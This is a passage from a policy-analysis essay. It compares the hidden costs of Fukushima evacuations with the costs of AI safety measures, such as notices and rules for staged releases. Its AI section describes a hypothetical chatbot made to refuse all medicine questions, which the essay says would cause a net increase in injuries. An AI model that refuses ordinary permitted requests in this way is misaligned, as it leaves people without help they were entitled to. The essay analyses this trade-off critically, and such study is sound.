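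Comparing 2,300 with one would be misleading. Doctors can recognise that a frail patient died after a badly organised move, but not that a few millisieverts caused a resident's cancer. Also, some of the indirect deaths resulted from the earthquake and tsunami and would have occurred without a nuclear accident.

Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, made a fairer comparison by expressing both harms as lost life expectancy. They studied 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes that evacuated within two weeks of the accident. The residents lost about 11,000 person-days of life to the evacuation, or 58 days each. If everyone had stayed and received 20 mSv, residents and staff would have lost about 1,100 person-days to radiation. Even at 100 mSv, they would have lost 5,800. If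 they had waited three months for a planned evacuation, they would have lost only 27 person-days to the radiation received during the wait.

These results do not show that every evacuation is a mistake. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) found that death rates at five nursing homes were about 2.7 times as high after evacuation as before, but varied greatly between homes. Better care during the move could therefore have prevented many deaths. Also, in the first days nobody knew how much more radiation the damaged reactors would release.

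Long-term relocation is easier to judge, because by then officials can measure the doses. In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) compared the cost of relocation with what people could reasonably pay for the life expectancy it saved. They concluded that long-term relocation was justified for none of the 160,000 people relocated after Fukushima and for 9% to 22% of the 335,000 relocated after Chernobyl. Their method leaves out fear of radiation, which would strengthen the case for relocation, and the loss of homes and communities, which would weaken it.

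### What AI safeguards cost

AI safeguards can backfire in the same way. Suppose the chatbot that causes 100 serious injuries a year through wrong advice about medicines also prevents 150 by telling people to see a doctor. If its developer makes it refuse all questions about medicines, there will be 50 more injuries a year overall, but a regulator who counted only injuries caused by chatbots would record 100 fewer.

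Other safeguards take too little from each person for anyone to notice. Suppose a safety notice takes each of a billion users two seconds a day. Over a year, that is about 12 minutes per user and 23,000 person-years in total. If the notice prevents 500 deaths that year, and each would have taken 40 years of life, it saves 20,000 person-years. On this count the notice does more harm than good, and it would have to prevent about 580 deaths to save as much time as it takes.

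Someone who rejects adding up small losses of time to outweigh deaths will find this absurd. Under limited aggregation, 12 minutes is too small a loss to weigh against a death, so the notice would be right even if it saved one person. But the case can also be judged without adding up different people's losses. If the risk is evenly spread, 500 fewer deaths reduce each user's yearly risk by 1 in 2 million, and each user can ask whether that is worth 12 minutes. The reduction is worth $6.60 at $13.2 million per statistical life, and the time is worth about $4 at $20 an hour. The notice is therefore worth more to each user than the time it takes, although it fails the comparison in years. The results differ because the comparison in years counts a minute of reading as a minute of life lost.

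If only some users are at risk, the developer can avoid most of the conflict by showing the notice only to them. If all 500 deaths would occur among a million vulnerable users, this would take 23 person-years instead of 23,000. In practice, any system for finding these users would make mistakes. If it flagged 10 million users, including 80% of the vulnerable ones, the notice would take about 230 person-years and prevent 400 deaths. That is worthwhile by any of these methods, though the 100 remaining deaths are a reason to improve the system.

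### Benefits in the same sum

A full account also includes what people gain from chatbots. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers in occupations where chatbots are useful, and users reported saving about 3% of their working time. That is a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, while the two-second notice takes 14 seconds a week. The savings are self-reported and come from one country, so multiplying them by a billion people would be as unreliable as doing the same with a small harm.

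There is also evidence of benefits to health. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a specialised chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Among those with depression who used it, symptoms fell by about half on average, a much larger improvement than in a group waiting for access. Researchers monitored the conversations, so the result does not apply directly to general chatbots. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants. An assessor cannot offset one result against the other without knowing how many people use chatbots in each way.

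The decision determines which benefits belong in the sum. If a regulator is considering a ban, all of them count, because users would lose them all. If a developer can correct dangerous medical advice without changing anything else, the hour saved at work is irrelevant, since users keep it either way. A company therefore cannot use its product's large total benefit to justify leaving a fault that would be cheap to fix.

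### Comparing decision rules

The table applies four possible rules to three invented products. A correction costing $20 million a year would halve the injuries from either of the first two. The regulator values preventing a serious injury at $1 million. The third product makes each user 0.01 standard deviations lonelier.

| Rule | 1 billion users, risk of 1 in 10 million | 1,000 users, risk of 1 in 100 | 1 billion users, slightly lonelier |
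|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 on each person's risk of injury | Passes | Fails | Does not apply |
| Price per injury | Correction required | Correction not required | Needs a price for loneliness |
| Duty to measure harm above 100 million users | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Release to 1% of users first | Harm too rare to detect | Too few users to detect harm | Can detect the harm |

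The limit protects the 1,000 people who face a high risk, but does nothing about the 100 injuries spread among a billion users. The price does the opposite, because the correction prevents 50 injuries at $400,000 each in the product with a billion users, but only 5 at $4 million each in the other. A regulator could apply the limit first, and then require any correction that costs less per injury prevented than the price.

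Radiation doses can be added up in person-rems, but there is no unit that everyone accepts for combining an injury with a slight increase in loneliness. A regulator could set a separate price for each harm, but someone would still have to choose those prices. Publishing them at least lets critics see what was chosen and lets companies know when they may stop spending to reduce a harm.

Graded action levels need much less information, because a company knows how many users it has long before anyone knows how much harm they suffer. The NRC's levels depend mainly on one person's dose, so copying them would miss diffuse harm. For AI, some levels would have to depend on total users or hours of use. Any such level creates a sharp cutoff, since a product with 99 million users would be exempt from a duty that applies at 100 million. The cutoff matters less if the duty is to measure harm than if it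 is to withdraw the product.

Staged release can supply some of the missing measurements. If a company first gave an update to a random 10 million of its billion users, it could detect a change in loneliness of about 0.001 SD and withdraw the update before the other 99% received it. A trial lasting a few weeks would not reveal the 1-in-10-million risk of injury, or harm that takes years to appear.

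Waiting also does a small harm to many people. If the update saves each user a minute a week, delaying it by four weeks for 990 million people loses them about 7,500 person-years in total. By the money method, that time is worth as much as preventing about 100 deaths, so a long delay for a minor update may be hard to justify. The case for waiting is much stronger when an update changes how a chatbot responds to people in crisis, or when the company could not easily reverse its effects.
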